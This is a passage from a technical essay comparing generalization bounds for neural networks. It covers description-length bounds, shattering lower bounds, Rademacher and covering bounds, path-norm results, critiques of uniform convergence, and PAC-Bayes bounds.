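But the constant is far greater than 1. For the activation ln(1 + e^x) and d = 1,000, one copy of the first layer's change takes about 2.4 million bits, and the activation construction multiplies this by 288, to about 700 million. The second layer's seed contains about 30,000 copies of the resulting description, or more than 2 × 10¹³ bits. With these constants, the seed length would fall below 32 bits per weight only at a width of about 5 billion. Rounding all the weights would give a much shorter seed at realistic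 sizes, but its length would again be proportional to the number of weights.

The prospects are better with one hidden layer and short inputs. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, with B = L = r = 1 and R = 5. Including constants, the method with several levels of accuracy needs roughly 59,000 sketches. Each takes about 20 bits just to name an entry of the matrix, so the description takes over a million bits, about as many as there are weights. With 10,000 hidden neurons and the same R, the number of weights rises to 10 million while the number of sketches stays the same, so the gain could appear at widths that people actually use. The guarantee from 60,000 examples would still not be useful, because the description takes far more than 60,000 bits. Scaling the inputs down to length 1 helps only if the weights do not move further to make up for it, because the bound depends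 on the product of B and R.

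## Checking whether the bound can be improved

An upper bound on sample complexity may be far larger than the true value. The way to find out is to prove a lower bound, which shows that some number of examples is not enough. Most of these proofs work by finding a set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

### Shattered points

A class of yes-or-no functions shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the rules "yes if x is at most t" have VC dimension 1, because t can be chosen to give a single number either label, but no t labels the smaller of two numbers "no" and the larger "yes".

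For real-valued functions, the definition needs a margin. A class shatters a set of inputs with margin γ if, for every way of labelling the inputs high or low, some function in the class is at least γ on the high ones and at most −γ on the low ones. The fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is the size of the largest such set. Some versions measure the margin from a threshold other than zero, or from a separate threshold for each input. Below, the margin is 1 unless stated otherwise.

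Shattering forces a large sample because the class can fit chance patterns in the labels. Suppose k shattered inputs are equally likely, and a fair coin decides the label of each example. As the output moves from −1 to 1, the loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 if the label is high and rises steadily from 0 to 1 if it is low. Because the labels are random, every function has a true loss of 1/2. In a sample of m examples, each input appears about m/k times, and one label usually outnumbers the other by chance. Some function in the class matches the more frequent label at every input, and its training loss is about 0.4√(k/m) below 1/2. With k = 1,000 and m = 60,000, this gap is 0.05. Keeping it below ε takes about 0.16k/ε² examples.

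For yes-or-no functions, order k/ε² examples are also enough in the worst case, where k is the VC dimension. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues proved the matching result for real-valued functions in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale* (2026). Here k is the largest number of inputs that a class can shatter with a distance of γ between high and low values, and order k/ε² examples keep every average within γ + ε of its expected value. Earlier results needed extra logarithmic factors or allowed an error of several times γ.

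### The 2019 lower bound

Daniely and Granot accompanied their 2019 upper bound with a lower bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The inputs have length √d, the spectral norms are at most 1, and the Frobenius norm bound R, measured from zero, is at most √d. They proved that this class shatters at least order

dR²/log² d

points, which matches the upper bound of dR² up to logarithms. A hidden layer of only R² neurons is enough.

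The proof begins with functions that add up k squares:

q(x) = λ₁⟨u₁, x⟩² + … + λ_k⟨u_k, x⟩²

The inputs have coordinates ±1, the u_i are perpendicular unit vectors, and each λ_i is at most a constant over √k in size. Choosing k directions in d dimensions leaves order dk free numbers. Since q is a linear function of the products x_i x_j, one might hope to shatter about dk points. The proof gets within a logarithm of that:

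1. Choose D inputs, where D is of order dk/log d, so that their lists of products are almost perpendicular to one another.
2. Draw the coefficients of the products at random from a Gaussian distribution. At each input the value is then high, low or in between with probability about 1/3 each, almost independently of the other inputs. Any one pattern of D values has probability at most (4/9)^D.
3. The coefficients that meet the norm conditions have total probability at least 0.7, so they produce at least 0.7 · (9/4)^D different patterns.
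4. By a counting lemma of Steele's, a class that shatters very few of the D inputs has not many more than 2^D patterns. Since 9/4 is greater than 2, the class must shatter a fixed fraction of them, at least about one in forty.

The remaining step is to build squares out of ReLUs. Averaging 4 · max(0, x − a) over a spread evenly between −1 and 1 gives exactly (x + 1)² for any x in that range. Daniely and Granot use a slightly different mixture that gives x². A few randomly chosen ReLU neurons can therefore approximate each square, with errors that mostly cancel. With order log d neurons per direction, the Frobenius norm is of order √(k log d). Setting k = R²/log d turns dk/log d into dR²/log² d.

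The number of neurons in this last step looks too small. With the sizes given in the proof, Hoeffding's inequality requires on the order of log³ d neurons per direction, so the theorem may need a higher power of the logarithm. The factor dR² should not change.

The logarithmic factors are large at ordinary sizes. For d = 1,000 and R = 5, with the constant set to 1 and logarithms in base 2, the lower bound is about 250 points. Linear functions with weight vectors of length 1 can shatter 1,000 inputs of length √1,000, so the theorem improves on them only when R is larger than about log d. For the same network and m = 60,000, the upper bound's bit count is about 64 million, so bounds described as "optimal up to logarithmic factors" differ here by a factor of about 250,000.

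### Smooth activations above, ReLU below

The two theorems also assume different activation functions, as Daniely and Granot acknowledge. The upper bound for deep networks requires a strongly bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU, and the lower bound uses ReLU. Strictly speaking, neither theorem shows that the other is tight.

With one hidden layer the mismatch disappears, because Daniely and Granot's 2022 upper bound covers ReLU. Both of its terms are necessary. If the activation multiplies by L, the class contains linear functions with weight vectors of length up to LrR, and learning these functions takes on the order of L²B²r²R²/ε² examples. Even if R = 0, the class contains linear functions with weight vectors of length up to Lr‖W⁰‖, so the bound also needs the ‖W⁰‖² term.

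For inputs with small norm, the activation function can make a large difference. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) studies networks in which only the spectral norm of the hidden layer is bounded. With ReLU, the number of shattered points can grow in proportion to the width, provided the inputs have enough coordinates. The paper's example is an n-by-n matrix with random entries ±1/√n. Its spectral norm stays below a constant as n grows, but taking the absolute value of every entry gives a matrix with spectral norm √n.

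A sufficiently smooth activation avoids this growth. For the error function, a sigmoid-shaped curve, with all norm bounds equal to 1, their theorem guarantees a Rademacher complexity of at most 0.1 with about 940 examples, at any width. But for inputs of length 3 it requires 75 billion examples, so it is of little use for inputs of length √d, as in the 2019 bounds. Smoothness alone cannot improve on dR² at that length, because the quadratic functions in the lower-bound proof can be computed by a network with a smooth activation, x².

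Vardi and colleagues also criticize the 2019 lower bound for tying both the input length and the width to d, which makes it unclear whether the bound comes from the length or the width. For shorter inputs in a fixed number of dimensions, a gap remains between the lower and upper bounds. Let P be the product of the bounds on the input length, the hidden layer's Frobenius norm and the output weights. For wide ReLU networks, their lower bound is P√d/ε points and their upper bound is P²/ε² examples, up to logarithms. With P = 5, ε = 0.1 and d = 100, these are 500 and 2,500.

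Lei and Xie prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant, even when they measure the hidden weights from initialization. However, it bounds the networks' Rademacher complexity, not the number of points they can shatter. Rademacher complexity grows with the size of the outputs, but a bounded loss might not depend on that size. For linear functions on inputs of length 1 with d coordinates, with weight vectors of length up to P, reducing the Rademacher complexity below ε takes order P²/ε² examples, however small d is. The same class can shatter at most a constant times d points around a common threshold.

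All these results limit the norm of a whole matrix, and limiting each weight separately does not help in the same way. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) considers networks of width W and depth L whose weights are at most B in absolute value, with B at least 1. For W and L of at least 60, the logarithm of the covering number is bounded above and below by constant multiples of W²L · log((W + 1)^L B^L/ε). W²L is roughly the number of weights, so this again amounts to counting parameters.

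### Activations that mix neurons

The 2022 upper bound depends on width only through logarithms, but it requires an element-wise activation. Daniely and Granot showed that this condition matters. For d ≥ 20 and any width T from d up to a limit exponential in d, they constructed a Lipschitz activation that acts on all the neurons together and lets the network shatter on the order of T points. Regardless of T, the inputs have length 1, the output weights have length at most 1, and R is of order √d.

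The construction works as follows:

1. Choose m = T/4 inputs of length 1, at least 1/2 apart.
2. Choose 2^m matrices, one for each labelling of the inputs, that map the d-dimensional inputs into T dimensions without changing any distances. Each has Frobenius norm √d.
3. Make sure that all m · 2^m resulting points are at least 1/2 apart. Random matrices allow this, because two random unit vectors in T dimensions are closer than 1/2 with probability below 2^(−T/4)/T² when T is large.
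4. Define the activation to be 1 or −1 at each of these points, according to the labelling and the input that produced it. A change of 2 over a distance of 1/2 is possible with Lipschitz constant 4.

The activation is a lookup table of every labelling, and the weights only select one. With d = 60, the width T can reach e^20, about 485 million, and the network shatters about 121 million points. With an element-wise activation, the sample complexity would be of order 60/ε², up to logarithmic factors. T is still only 1/d of the network's Td weights, and Daniely and Granot leave open whether some Lipschitz activation makes the sample complexity grow in proportion to the number of weights.

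The limit on the width is exponential for a reason. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, proved that if the reference matrix is zero, the sample complexity stays finite at any width but can be exponential in L²R²/ε². A matrix with Frobenius norm R is close to one of rank R²/ε², so the network is close to a Lipschitz function of that many variables, and covering all such functions takes exponentially many bits.

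With a nonzero reference matrix there is no such limit. Even if training changes the matrix by a Frobenius norm of at most 1, a wide enough network can shatter any number of points. In Magen and Shamir's construction, the reference matrix turns the i-th input into a code for the number i. The change in the weights adds a second code, the same for all inputs, which identifies the entire labelling. The activation maps the two codes to the i-th label. Each of the 2^m labellings of m inputs can have its own second code because the unit ball in m dimensions contains at least 2^m points that are at least 1/2 apart.

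Learning can still be easy if the fixed function is a convex loss. Stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example, then gets within ε of the best possible true loss using R²L²/ε² examples, or 100 examples for R = L = 1 and ε = 0.1. Other functions in the class may have large gaps, but its guarantee does not require those gaps to be small. Approximate description length bounds the largest gap in the class, so it cannot explain why learning succeeds in this case.

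### When a short description must exist

In 2019 Daniely and Granot asked whether their framework is "complete", meaning that every learnable class has a small approximate description length. Daniely and Katzhendler studied this question in 2022, using their relaxed definition.

For yes-or-no functions, the approximate description length equals the VC dimension V up to a constant factor. The lower bound follows from counting. A set of V shattered inputs has 2^V labellings, and any list of functions that comes close to all of them must have a number of entries exponential in V. An n-bit description gives a list whose length has a logarithm of order n, so n must be at least of order V.

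For the other direction, one could write down a function's labels on the m inputs exactly. A class of VC dimension 10 produces at most (em/10)^10 labellings, so this takes about 140 bits for m = 60,000, and more as m grows. Daniely and Katzhendler remove the dependence on m with a covering lemma of Haussler's. For a class of VC dimension V, the lemma gives a set of (C/ε)^V functions, where C is a constant. Every function in the class agrees with at least one function in this set on all but a fraction ε of the inputs, however many inputs there are.

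They turn such covers into a description with the nested-cover method described earlier, in which the encoder sends one reweighted step between successive covers, or nothing. Suppose 2^(V/ε) functions cover the class at every distance ε, and the encoder sends the step to the cover at distance 1/2^j with probability 2^(−1.5j). The bits and the variance then add up as follows:

| Step j | Probability | Bits if sent, at most | Expected bits | Contribution to the variance bound |
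|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 4V | 1.4V | 6.4 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 8V | 1.0V | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 16V | 0.7V | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 32V | 0.5V | 2.3 |
| All steps | 0.55 | | 4.8V | 21.7 |

Averaging 22 copies brings the variance below 1 and takes about 106V bits, plus a few to identify the steps. The constant is much larger when the covers need nearly V/ε² bits, for example about 14,500 when they need V/ε^1.9 bits.

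This is nearly an equivalence for functions with a single real output. A description length of n gives covers of order n/ε² bits, and covers that grow slightly more slowly than V/ε² give a description length of order V. The theorem narrowly excludes covers of exactly V/ε² bits. The correction from the 2022 paper can handle them, but it adds a factor of order log² m.

### A rotated cube

For functions with many outputs, the approximate description length can be far too large. Daniely and Katzhendler's counterexample has one input, so each function is a vector of outputs. They start with the 2^d corners of a cube, the vectors whose d coordinates are each ±1. They then map this cube into a space of much higher dimension n, using an n × d matrix A whose entries are all ±1/√n and whose columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

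Each coordinate of a rotated corner is a sum of d terms of size 1/√n, so its absolute value is at most d/√n. With d = 100 and n = 2^27, about 134 million, this is less than 0.0087. The zero vector is within 0.0087 of every corner in every coordinate, so this one point covers the whole class at that distance. At finer distances, 100 bits are enough to specify any corner exactly.

Rotation does not change the approximate description length, however. If X is a 1-estimator of a corner s, then AX is a 1-estimator of As, because the definition treats all directions alike. Multiplying by the transpose Aᵀ turns a description of the rotated cube back into one of the original. The original cube needs at least order d/log d bits, since its corners differ by 2 in some coordinate and a cover at any distance below 1 needs a separate entry for each. (The theorem states d, but the proof gives d/log d. Counting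 copies that are accurate in most coordinates, instead of all of them, does give order d.)

The resulting bound on the gap is much too loose. If the loss is 1-Lipschitz in the largest coordinate, replacing any rotated corner with the zero vector changes the loss by at most 0.0087, so every gap in the class is within 0.018 of the gap for the zero vector, whatever the sample size. The description-length bound is of order √(100/m), which is still 0.1 at m = 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

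The extra bits would matter if another layer followed, because that layer could multiply by Aᵀ, which has spectral norm 1, and recover the original corners with coordinates ±1. A cover that measures only the largest coordinate cannot guarantee accuracy after this multiplication, while a 1-estimator can. The counterexample relies on a property that is useful in hidden layers but unnecessary at the output.

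Measuring the covers with a different norm does not restore the equivalence. Daniely and Katzhendler show that, for any norm in which a description length of d guarantees covers of at most d/ε² bits, there is a set in d⁴ dimensions whose covers need at most 1/ε² bits but whose approximate description length is at least d. The guarantee implies that small balls in that norm have large volume, so they contain long vectors in many perpendicular directions, and a rotated cube fits inside. Daniely and Katzhendler describe all the gaps they know of as "artificial and carefully constructed", and leave open how well the method works for other classes of interest.

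## Choosing between bit counting and norm-based bounds

Approximate description length is one of several ways to make a bound depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Most of the others bound Rademacher complexity instead of describing a network in bits. We used Rademacher complexity earlier to relate covers to the generalization gap.

### Rademacher complexity

As in the earlier proof, let s₁, …, s_m be random signs, one for each training input. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions is

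E[largest value over h of (1/m) · (s₁h(x₁) + … + s_m h(x_m))]

Rademacher complexity is 0 for a class with only one function, and 1 for the class of all patterns of +1 and −1 on the m inputs. The generalization gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses, plus a term that allows for an unlucky sample. In Lei and Xie's version of the bound, that term is 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for a loss between 0 and 1.

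Linear functions are an example of how a norm enters the bound. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most M and the inputs have length at most B. The w that best matches the signs points in the same direction as the sum s₁x₁ + … + s_m x_m, so the largest average of sᵢ(w·xᵢ) is M/m times the length of that sum. The sum is a random walk of m steps. The cross terms in its squared length average to zero, so its mean squared length is ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_m‖², which is at most mB². Its expected length is then at most B√m, and the Rademacher complexity is at most MB/√m. This bound has no logarithms and does not depend on the number of weights. With M = 10 and B = 1, it is the earlier bound of 10/√m.

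The contraction lemma extends this to nonlinear functions of a single output. Applying an L-Lipschitz function to the output multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most L.

### Peeling off layers

For ReLU networks, the standard technique removes one layer at a time, starting at the output. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights doubles its output, so the length of its weight vector factors out. If a layer's matrix has Frobenius norm at most F, the best match with the random signs comes from giving the whole norm to a single neuron, so the bound doesn't depend on the layer's width. The contraction lemma then removes the ReLU, which leaves a factor of 2F times the same quantity for a network with one fewer layer.

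After the last step, the bound is B/√m times the product of all the Frobenius norms, with an extra factor of 2 for each hidden layer. In *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) reduced the product of these 2s to about √(1.4t) + 1 for t layers. They peeled the layers inside an exponential and took the logarithm at the end, which turns the product into a sum. For ten layers, the factor falls from 512 to 4.7.

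The main weakness of peeling is that the product of Frobenius norms remains in the bound. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of standard initial weights has a Frobenius norm of about 32, so each additional hidden layer multiplies the required number of examples by about 1,000. Measuring the weights by their distance from initialization would help, but Lei and Xie point out that the factoring step then fails, because doubling the change in a neuron's weights does not double the change in its output.

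### Covering each layer in turn

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) measure the distance of the weights from a reference matrix and build a cover for the whole network layer by layer. They first cover the possible outputs of the first layer on the training inputs. They then pass each entry of that cover through the activation, cover the next layer's possible outputs for that entry, and repeat this through the remaining layers. The sizes of the covers multiply, so the numbers of bits needed to pick an entry from each cover add up. The next layer multiplies an error by at most the spectral norm of its matrix times the Lipschitz constant of the activation.

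Some norm-based bounds measure the change in a layer's weight matrix by its (2,1) norm, the sum of the lengths of its rows. Each row contains the changes to one neuron's incoming weights. If training changes only one neuron, the (2,1) norm equals the Frobenius norm of the change, R. If it changes all d neurons by the same amount, each row has length R/√d and the (2,1) norm is √d · R.

A bound based on the (2,1) norm can handle activations that mix neurons, such as max-pooling. It is consistent with Daniely and Granot's lookup-table activation, which can shatter on the order of T points at width T. The random matrices in that construction have a (2,1) norm of about √(dT), so the bound also grows with T.

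Bartlett and colleagues used their bound to compare datasets, not to certify a particular network. For each image, they computed the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, and divided it by the bound's measure of the network's complexity. For AlexNet, an image classifier, these normalized margins were largest on the handwritten digits of MNIST, smaller on CIFAR-10, and smaller still on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The margins on CIFAR-100 were about as small as those on CIFAR-10 with random labels. The normalized margins stabilized during training even though the weights kept growing. A norm-based bound can therefore rank tasks sensibly even when its numerical value is useless.

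### The bounds in the same units

The table below uses the setting of the 2019 description-length theorem. All layers have width d, the inputs have length √d, there is one output, and the spectral norms are constants. R is the Frobenius distance of a layer from its reference matrix, and F is the layer's Frobenius norm. The sample complexity is the fifth column divided by ε². The table omits constants and logarithms, and the second column also omits depth factors. The last column assumes d = 1,000, R = 5, F = √d, three layers where the theorem allows them, and changes spread evenly over the neurons.

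| Bound | Depth | Activation | Measure of size | Order of examples × ε² | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter counting | Any, factor t² | Piecewise linear, such as ReLU | Number of weights | d² | 10⁶ |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any, factor t³ | Any Lipschitz function that is zero at zero | (2,1) distance b from the reference | db², at most d²R² | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Golowich and colleagues | Any, factor t | ReLU and similar | Frobenius norm from zero | dF^(2(t−1)) | 10⁹ |
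| Vardi and colleagues | One hidden layer | Any element-wise Lipschitz | Frobenius norm from zero | dF² | 10⁶ |
| Magen and Shamir | One hidden layer | Smooth, element-wise | Frobenius distance from the reference | d²R² | 2.5 × 10⁷ |
| Daniely and Granot, 2019 | Any constant depth | Strongly bounded | Frobenius distance from the reference | dR² | 2.5 × 10⁴ |
| Daniely and Granot, 2022 | One hidden layer | Any element-wise Lipschitz | Frobenius distance from the reference | dR² | 2.5 × 10⁴ |
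| Lei and Xie | One hidden layer | Any element-wise Lipschitz | Path-norm κ of the change | d(κ² + 1), at most order dR² | Up to 2.5 × 10⁴ |

The entry for Magen and Shamir depends heavily on input length because their bound contains a term proportional to the squared input length times R‖W⁰‖, which produces the extra factor d. For inputs of length 1, their bound is of order R²/ε² and depends on the width only through ‖W⁰‖. They also proved a width-independent bound for deeper networks with any element-wise Lipschitz activation, but only for weights measured from zero.

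For networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and weights measured from zero, peeling already gives dF², without the logarithms in the description-length bound. The description-length bound has its clearest advantage for deeper networks whose weights stay close to a nonzero reference matrix.

### What random copies gain over covers

Bartlett and colleagues' bound and the 2019 description-length bound differ by a factor of d because the two methods measure the error in a hidden layer differently. The errors in a cover are fixed, so the next layer's weights could line up with them, and the total length of the error vector has to be small. With a random copy, only the variance in each direction has to be small.

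The sketches from earlier show the difference. A sketch of a matrix with Frobenius norm R, applied to an input of length √d, has a variance of about 2dR² in the worst direction. The total squared error over all d outputs can be d times as large. With d = 1,000 and R = 5, averaging about 50,000 sketches reduces the variance in every direction to 1, but it can take 50 million sketches to reduce the total squared error to 1.

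Bartlett and colleagues could also have used the Frobenius norm in their covers. They chose the (2,1) norm because, as they note, the Frobenius norm introduces an extra factor of the dimension, even when the inputs form an identity matrix.

The random copies take many bits. Covering needs a single logarithm, ln(2d²), for the whole network, while the description-length bound gains another factor of log d with each layer. Covers also work with ReLU at any depth, because a small error stays small after a Lipschitz function. The constants differ even more. For three layers with d = 1,000, R = 5, spectral norms of at most 1 and the changes spread evenly over the neurons, Bartlett and colleagues' theorem gives a cover at distance 1 that takes about 4.4 billion bits. In the earlier calculation, the seed for the second layer alone took more than 2 × 10¹³ bits. The cover therefore needs several thousand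 times fewer bits at this width. Its bound grows faster with width, but the two counts would cross only at widths in the millions.

### The path-norm of the change

Lei and Xie's bound, published in April 2026, improves on the Frobenius norm in a different way. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, they measure the change by the path-norm, the total that hardly changed with width in their experiment on ones and sevens:

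κ = |v₁| · ‖w₁ − w₁⁰‖ + … + |v_T| · ‖w_T − w_T⁰‖

where w_j holds the incoming weights of neuron j, w_j⁰ their reference values, and v_j the neuron's output weight. The path-norm is never larger than rR, where r is the length of the vector of output weights. It can be much smaller. If all T output weights are 1/√T and only one neuron changes, by a distance of 1, then rR = 1 but κ = 1/√T. With 10,000 neurons, κ is 0.01.

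The proof splits the neurons at a distance of κ/(r√T). For neurons that moved less than this, a direct variance calculation shows that together they add at most √5 · κ times the usual factor B/√m, for a 1-Lipschitz activation. For the others, the proof divides each neuron's change in output by the distance its weights moved. Their total contribution to the network's change is then a weighted sum of these normalized functions, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most κ. Such a sum cannot match the random signs better than κ times the best single function, so the proof only has to bound the best of T neurons, which adds a factor of about √(ln T). It does this separately for neurons that moved between one and two times the threshold, between two and four times, and so on, so that the division never changes the scale by more than a factor of 2.

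For a 1-Lipschitz activation that is zero at zero, the bound on the Rademacher complexity simplifies to

(B/√m) · [r‖W⁰‖ + κ(2 + √5 + c)]

If κ = rR, c is about 9 for 1,000 neurons and about 12 for 262,144 neurons. The full version uses the actual training inputs instead of the largest possible length B.

These explicit constants allow a direct comparison with description length. The earlier network with 1,000 inputs, 1,000 hidden neurons, B = L = r = 1 and R = 5 needed more than a million bits to describe, so 60,000 examples gave no useful guarantee. For the same network with ‖W⁰‖ = 2 and δ = 0.05, the gap is below about 0.58 by Lei and Xie's bound in the worst case, κ = 5. With κ = 1, the bound would be about 0.14. For a network with one hidden layer, the direct Rademacher calculation is clearly the better choice for a numerical guarantee.

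Lei and Xie's lower bound applies to ReLU networks. Let r₀ be the length of the shortest reference weight vector of any neuron. If R is at least r₀, the class contains networks in which all the output weight is on that neuron and its weight vector can be any vector of length at most R − r₀. Since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x), these networks match random signs at least half as well as linear functions do. This gives a lower bound of order (R − r₀)rB/√m when all inputs have length B, and a second construction adds a term for the reference weights.

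The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant when the inputs spread over many directions and R is at least 2r₀, but a factor of √(ln T) remains between them when the inputs all lie close to one line. This is because the factor c applies only to the part of the upper bound that measures how far the inputs extend in their most common direction, and this part is small when the inputs are spread out.

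### Lei and Xie's experiments

Lei and Xie tested the bound on two tasks with two classes each:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Ones against sevens | Airplanes against automobiles |
| Training images | 13,007 | 10,000 |
| Hidden neurons | 64 to 262,144 | 64 to 131,072 |
| Maximum passes through the data | 20 | 50 |

In the experiments, each image was scaled to length 1, both layers of a ReLU network were trained with stochastic gradient descent, and each run was repeated with five random seeds. The loss falls steadily from 1 to 0 as the score for the correct class rises from 0 to 1. The widest MNIST network has about 268 million weights in its hidden layer, over 20,000 times the number of training images.

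With all constants included, Lei and Xie's bound stayed below 1 at every width on both datasets, and none of the other bounds they calculated did so in every setting. Daniely and Granot's bound appears only in a comparison of leading terms because its constants are hard to track. The comparison with Magen and Shamir is also not quite like for like. Their theorem requires a smooth activation, which ReLU is not, and Lei and Xie left out the smoothness term.

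A bound below 1 is a modest result for these tasks. A classifier that always confidently gives the same answer has a loss of about 0.5, so a gap bound between 0.5 and 1 does not show that the network beats guessing. The bound also cannot get very small with this much data, because the terms that do not depend on the weights add up to at least 0.12 for 13,007 images and δ = 0.05. Still, it is remarkable that the bound stays below 1 while the number of neurons grows by a factor of 4,096. Lei and Xie leave the extension to deeper networks open.

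### Can a bound for a whole class explain a trained network?

All the bounds in the table rely on uniform convergence, the property that training loss and true loss are close for every function in a class at once. In another 2019 paper, *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter constructed cases where training works well but uniform convergence fails, even if the class contains only the models that gradient descent typically produces.

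A simplified version of their linear example shows how this can happen. There are 1,000 training examples with labels y = ±1. Each input has one useful coordinate, equal to 0.0224y, and 100,000 coordinates of random noise with a total length of about 1. One step of gradient descent from zero gives a weight vector proportional to y₁x₁ + … + y_m x_m. Multiply each score by the correct label, so that a positive result means a correct answer:

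| Example | Useful coordinate | Its own noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Training example | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The noise in the other examples changes each total by about 0.1. The classifier therefore misclassifies about three in ten million new examples, but practically every reversed example.

Reversing the noise in every training example produces a training set that is just as likely as the original. Any class that contains the usual results of training must therefore also contain the classifier trained on the reversed set. That classifier is almost perfect on new data but wrong on almost every example in the original training set, so the largest difference between training error and true error in the class is close to 1.

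This difference is harmless in itself, since the training error is the higher of the two. But random signs are symmetric, so a bound based on Rademacher complexity limits differences in both directions and cannot fall much below 1 here. The same applies to approximate description length. The norm calculation gives a similar value, since the weight vector has length about 39 and 39/√1,000 is about 1.2. More data would not help if the useful coordinate shrank to keep the example the same, because the length of the weight vector grows like √m. Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements suggest a similar difficulty in real networks, where the distance from initialization also grew with the amount of data.

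They found the same effect in a wide ReLU network that learned to classify points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The network classified new points accurately, but it misclassified training points when they were moved to the other sphere and given its label.

Two replies from 2020 keep uniform convergence but apply it differently. *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, by Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, replaces the trained classifier with a simpler one that behaves similarly on new data. In the example above, setting all the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier that uses a single coordinate, so it belongs to a very small class with a small gap. This classifier makes no training errors, and its true error is within three in ten million of the original's.

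In *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, Lijia Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro confirmed that two-sided uniform convergence cannot explain why, in noisy linear regression, the smallest weight vector that fits the data exactly predicts well. But uniform convergence can explain this if it is restricted to weight vectors with zero training error and limited norm. In the example above, this restriction excludes the classifier trained on the reversed sample, which gets the original examples wrong.

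I find both replies persuasive as defences of the general idea, but neither rescues the bounds in the table.

 Those bounds use neither a simpler stand-in for the trained model nor its training error.

### Following gradient descent instead

Other researchers analyse the training algorithm instead of the class of networks. One approach is algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained network changes when one training example changes. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several such results for smooth networks with one hidden layer, where the error above the best possible falls like 1/√m.

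Their own work covers deep networks with smooth activations and squared loss. They compare the network with a kernel method, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. Here the similarity of two inputs is the inner product of the network's gradients at initialization, in the limit of infinite width. The proof has three steps:

1. In a wide network, the similarities at initialization are close to their infinite-width values.
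2. Gradient descent on the network and gradient descent with the kernel then produce similar predictions, as long as training does not go on too long.
3. The known error rates for the kernel method therefore carry over to the network.

The squared difference between the two sets of predictions is at most of order d(ηT)⁴ divided by the width, where η is the step size and T is now the number of steps. The constant in this bound grows exponentially with depth.

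This avoids Nagarajan and Kolter's objection because the proof never requires a small gap for networks that training did not produce. However, the network has to be very wide. If the target function is just smooth enough to belong to the kernel's own class, and nothing further is assumed about the kernel, the error above the best possible falls like 1/√m, but the width must be at least of order d · m^2.5. For d = 1,000 and m = 60,000, that is about 9 × 10¹⁴ neurons per layer, before constants and logarithms. Zhou and colleagues' theorem also depends on the smoothness of the target function, which is unknown, so it gives a rate of learning and not a number we could calculate for a particular trained network.

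## Choosing between bit counting and PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds also replace the trained network with a random one, which draws new weights from a distribution for every prediction. They measure its complexity by a KL divergence instead of a number of bits. This divergence depends on the distribution that training produced, so it can be small for one trained network even if the class of networks is enormous.

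### The bound and its proof

The bound compares two distributions over models. The prior P is fixed before the data arrive, and the posterior Q may depend on the data in any way. The KL divergence from P to Q is

KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(Q(h)/P(h))], with h drawn from Q

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if Q can produce models that P rules out. Let L_S(Q) and L_D(Q) be the training loss and true loss, averaged over models drawn from Q. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

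L_D(Q) − L_S(Q) ≤ √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

*A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (Maurer, 2013) gives a short proof of a slightly stronger result. Let kl(p‖q) be the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q.

1. Take one model h, fixed in advance. Over random training sets of at least eight examples, the mean of e^(m·kl(L_S(h)‖L_D(h))) is at most 2√m.
2. Draw h from the prior instead. The prior does not depend on the data, so the mean over both models and training sets is still at most 2√m.
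3. Switch from the prior to the posterior. This subtracts KL(Q‖P) from the exponent, and the mean remains at most 2√m however Q depends on the data.
4. By Markov's inequality, the exponent exceeds ln(2√m/δ) with probability at most δ.

The PAC-Bayes-kl bound is kl(L_S(Q)‖L_D(Q)) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) explains how the square-root form follows from Pinsker's inequality, kl(p‖q) ≥ 2(p − q)². The kl form is better when the training loss is close to zero, because it then bounds the true loss by about KL(Q‖P)/m instead of √(KL(Q‖P)/(2m)).

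Since the bound holds for all posteriors at once, we can choose the posterior that makes it smallest. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (2023) gives the best posterior for a slightly looser version of the bound. This posterior is found by multiplying the prior probability of each setting of the weights by e^(−λmL_S), where λ is a constant between 0 and 2, and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

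### Recovering the finite-class bound

Suppose the posterior puts all its probability on a single model h. The KL divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), as *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes. If the prior is uniform over 2^n functions, this is n ln 2, and the bound becomes

gap ≤ √[(n ln 2 + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)]

This is the earlier finite-class bound with an extra ln(2√m) term, which is about 6.2 for m = 60,000. For a 10,000-bit description, both bounds are 0.24.

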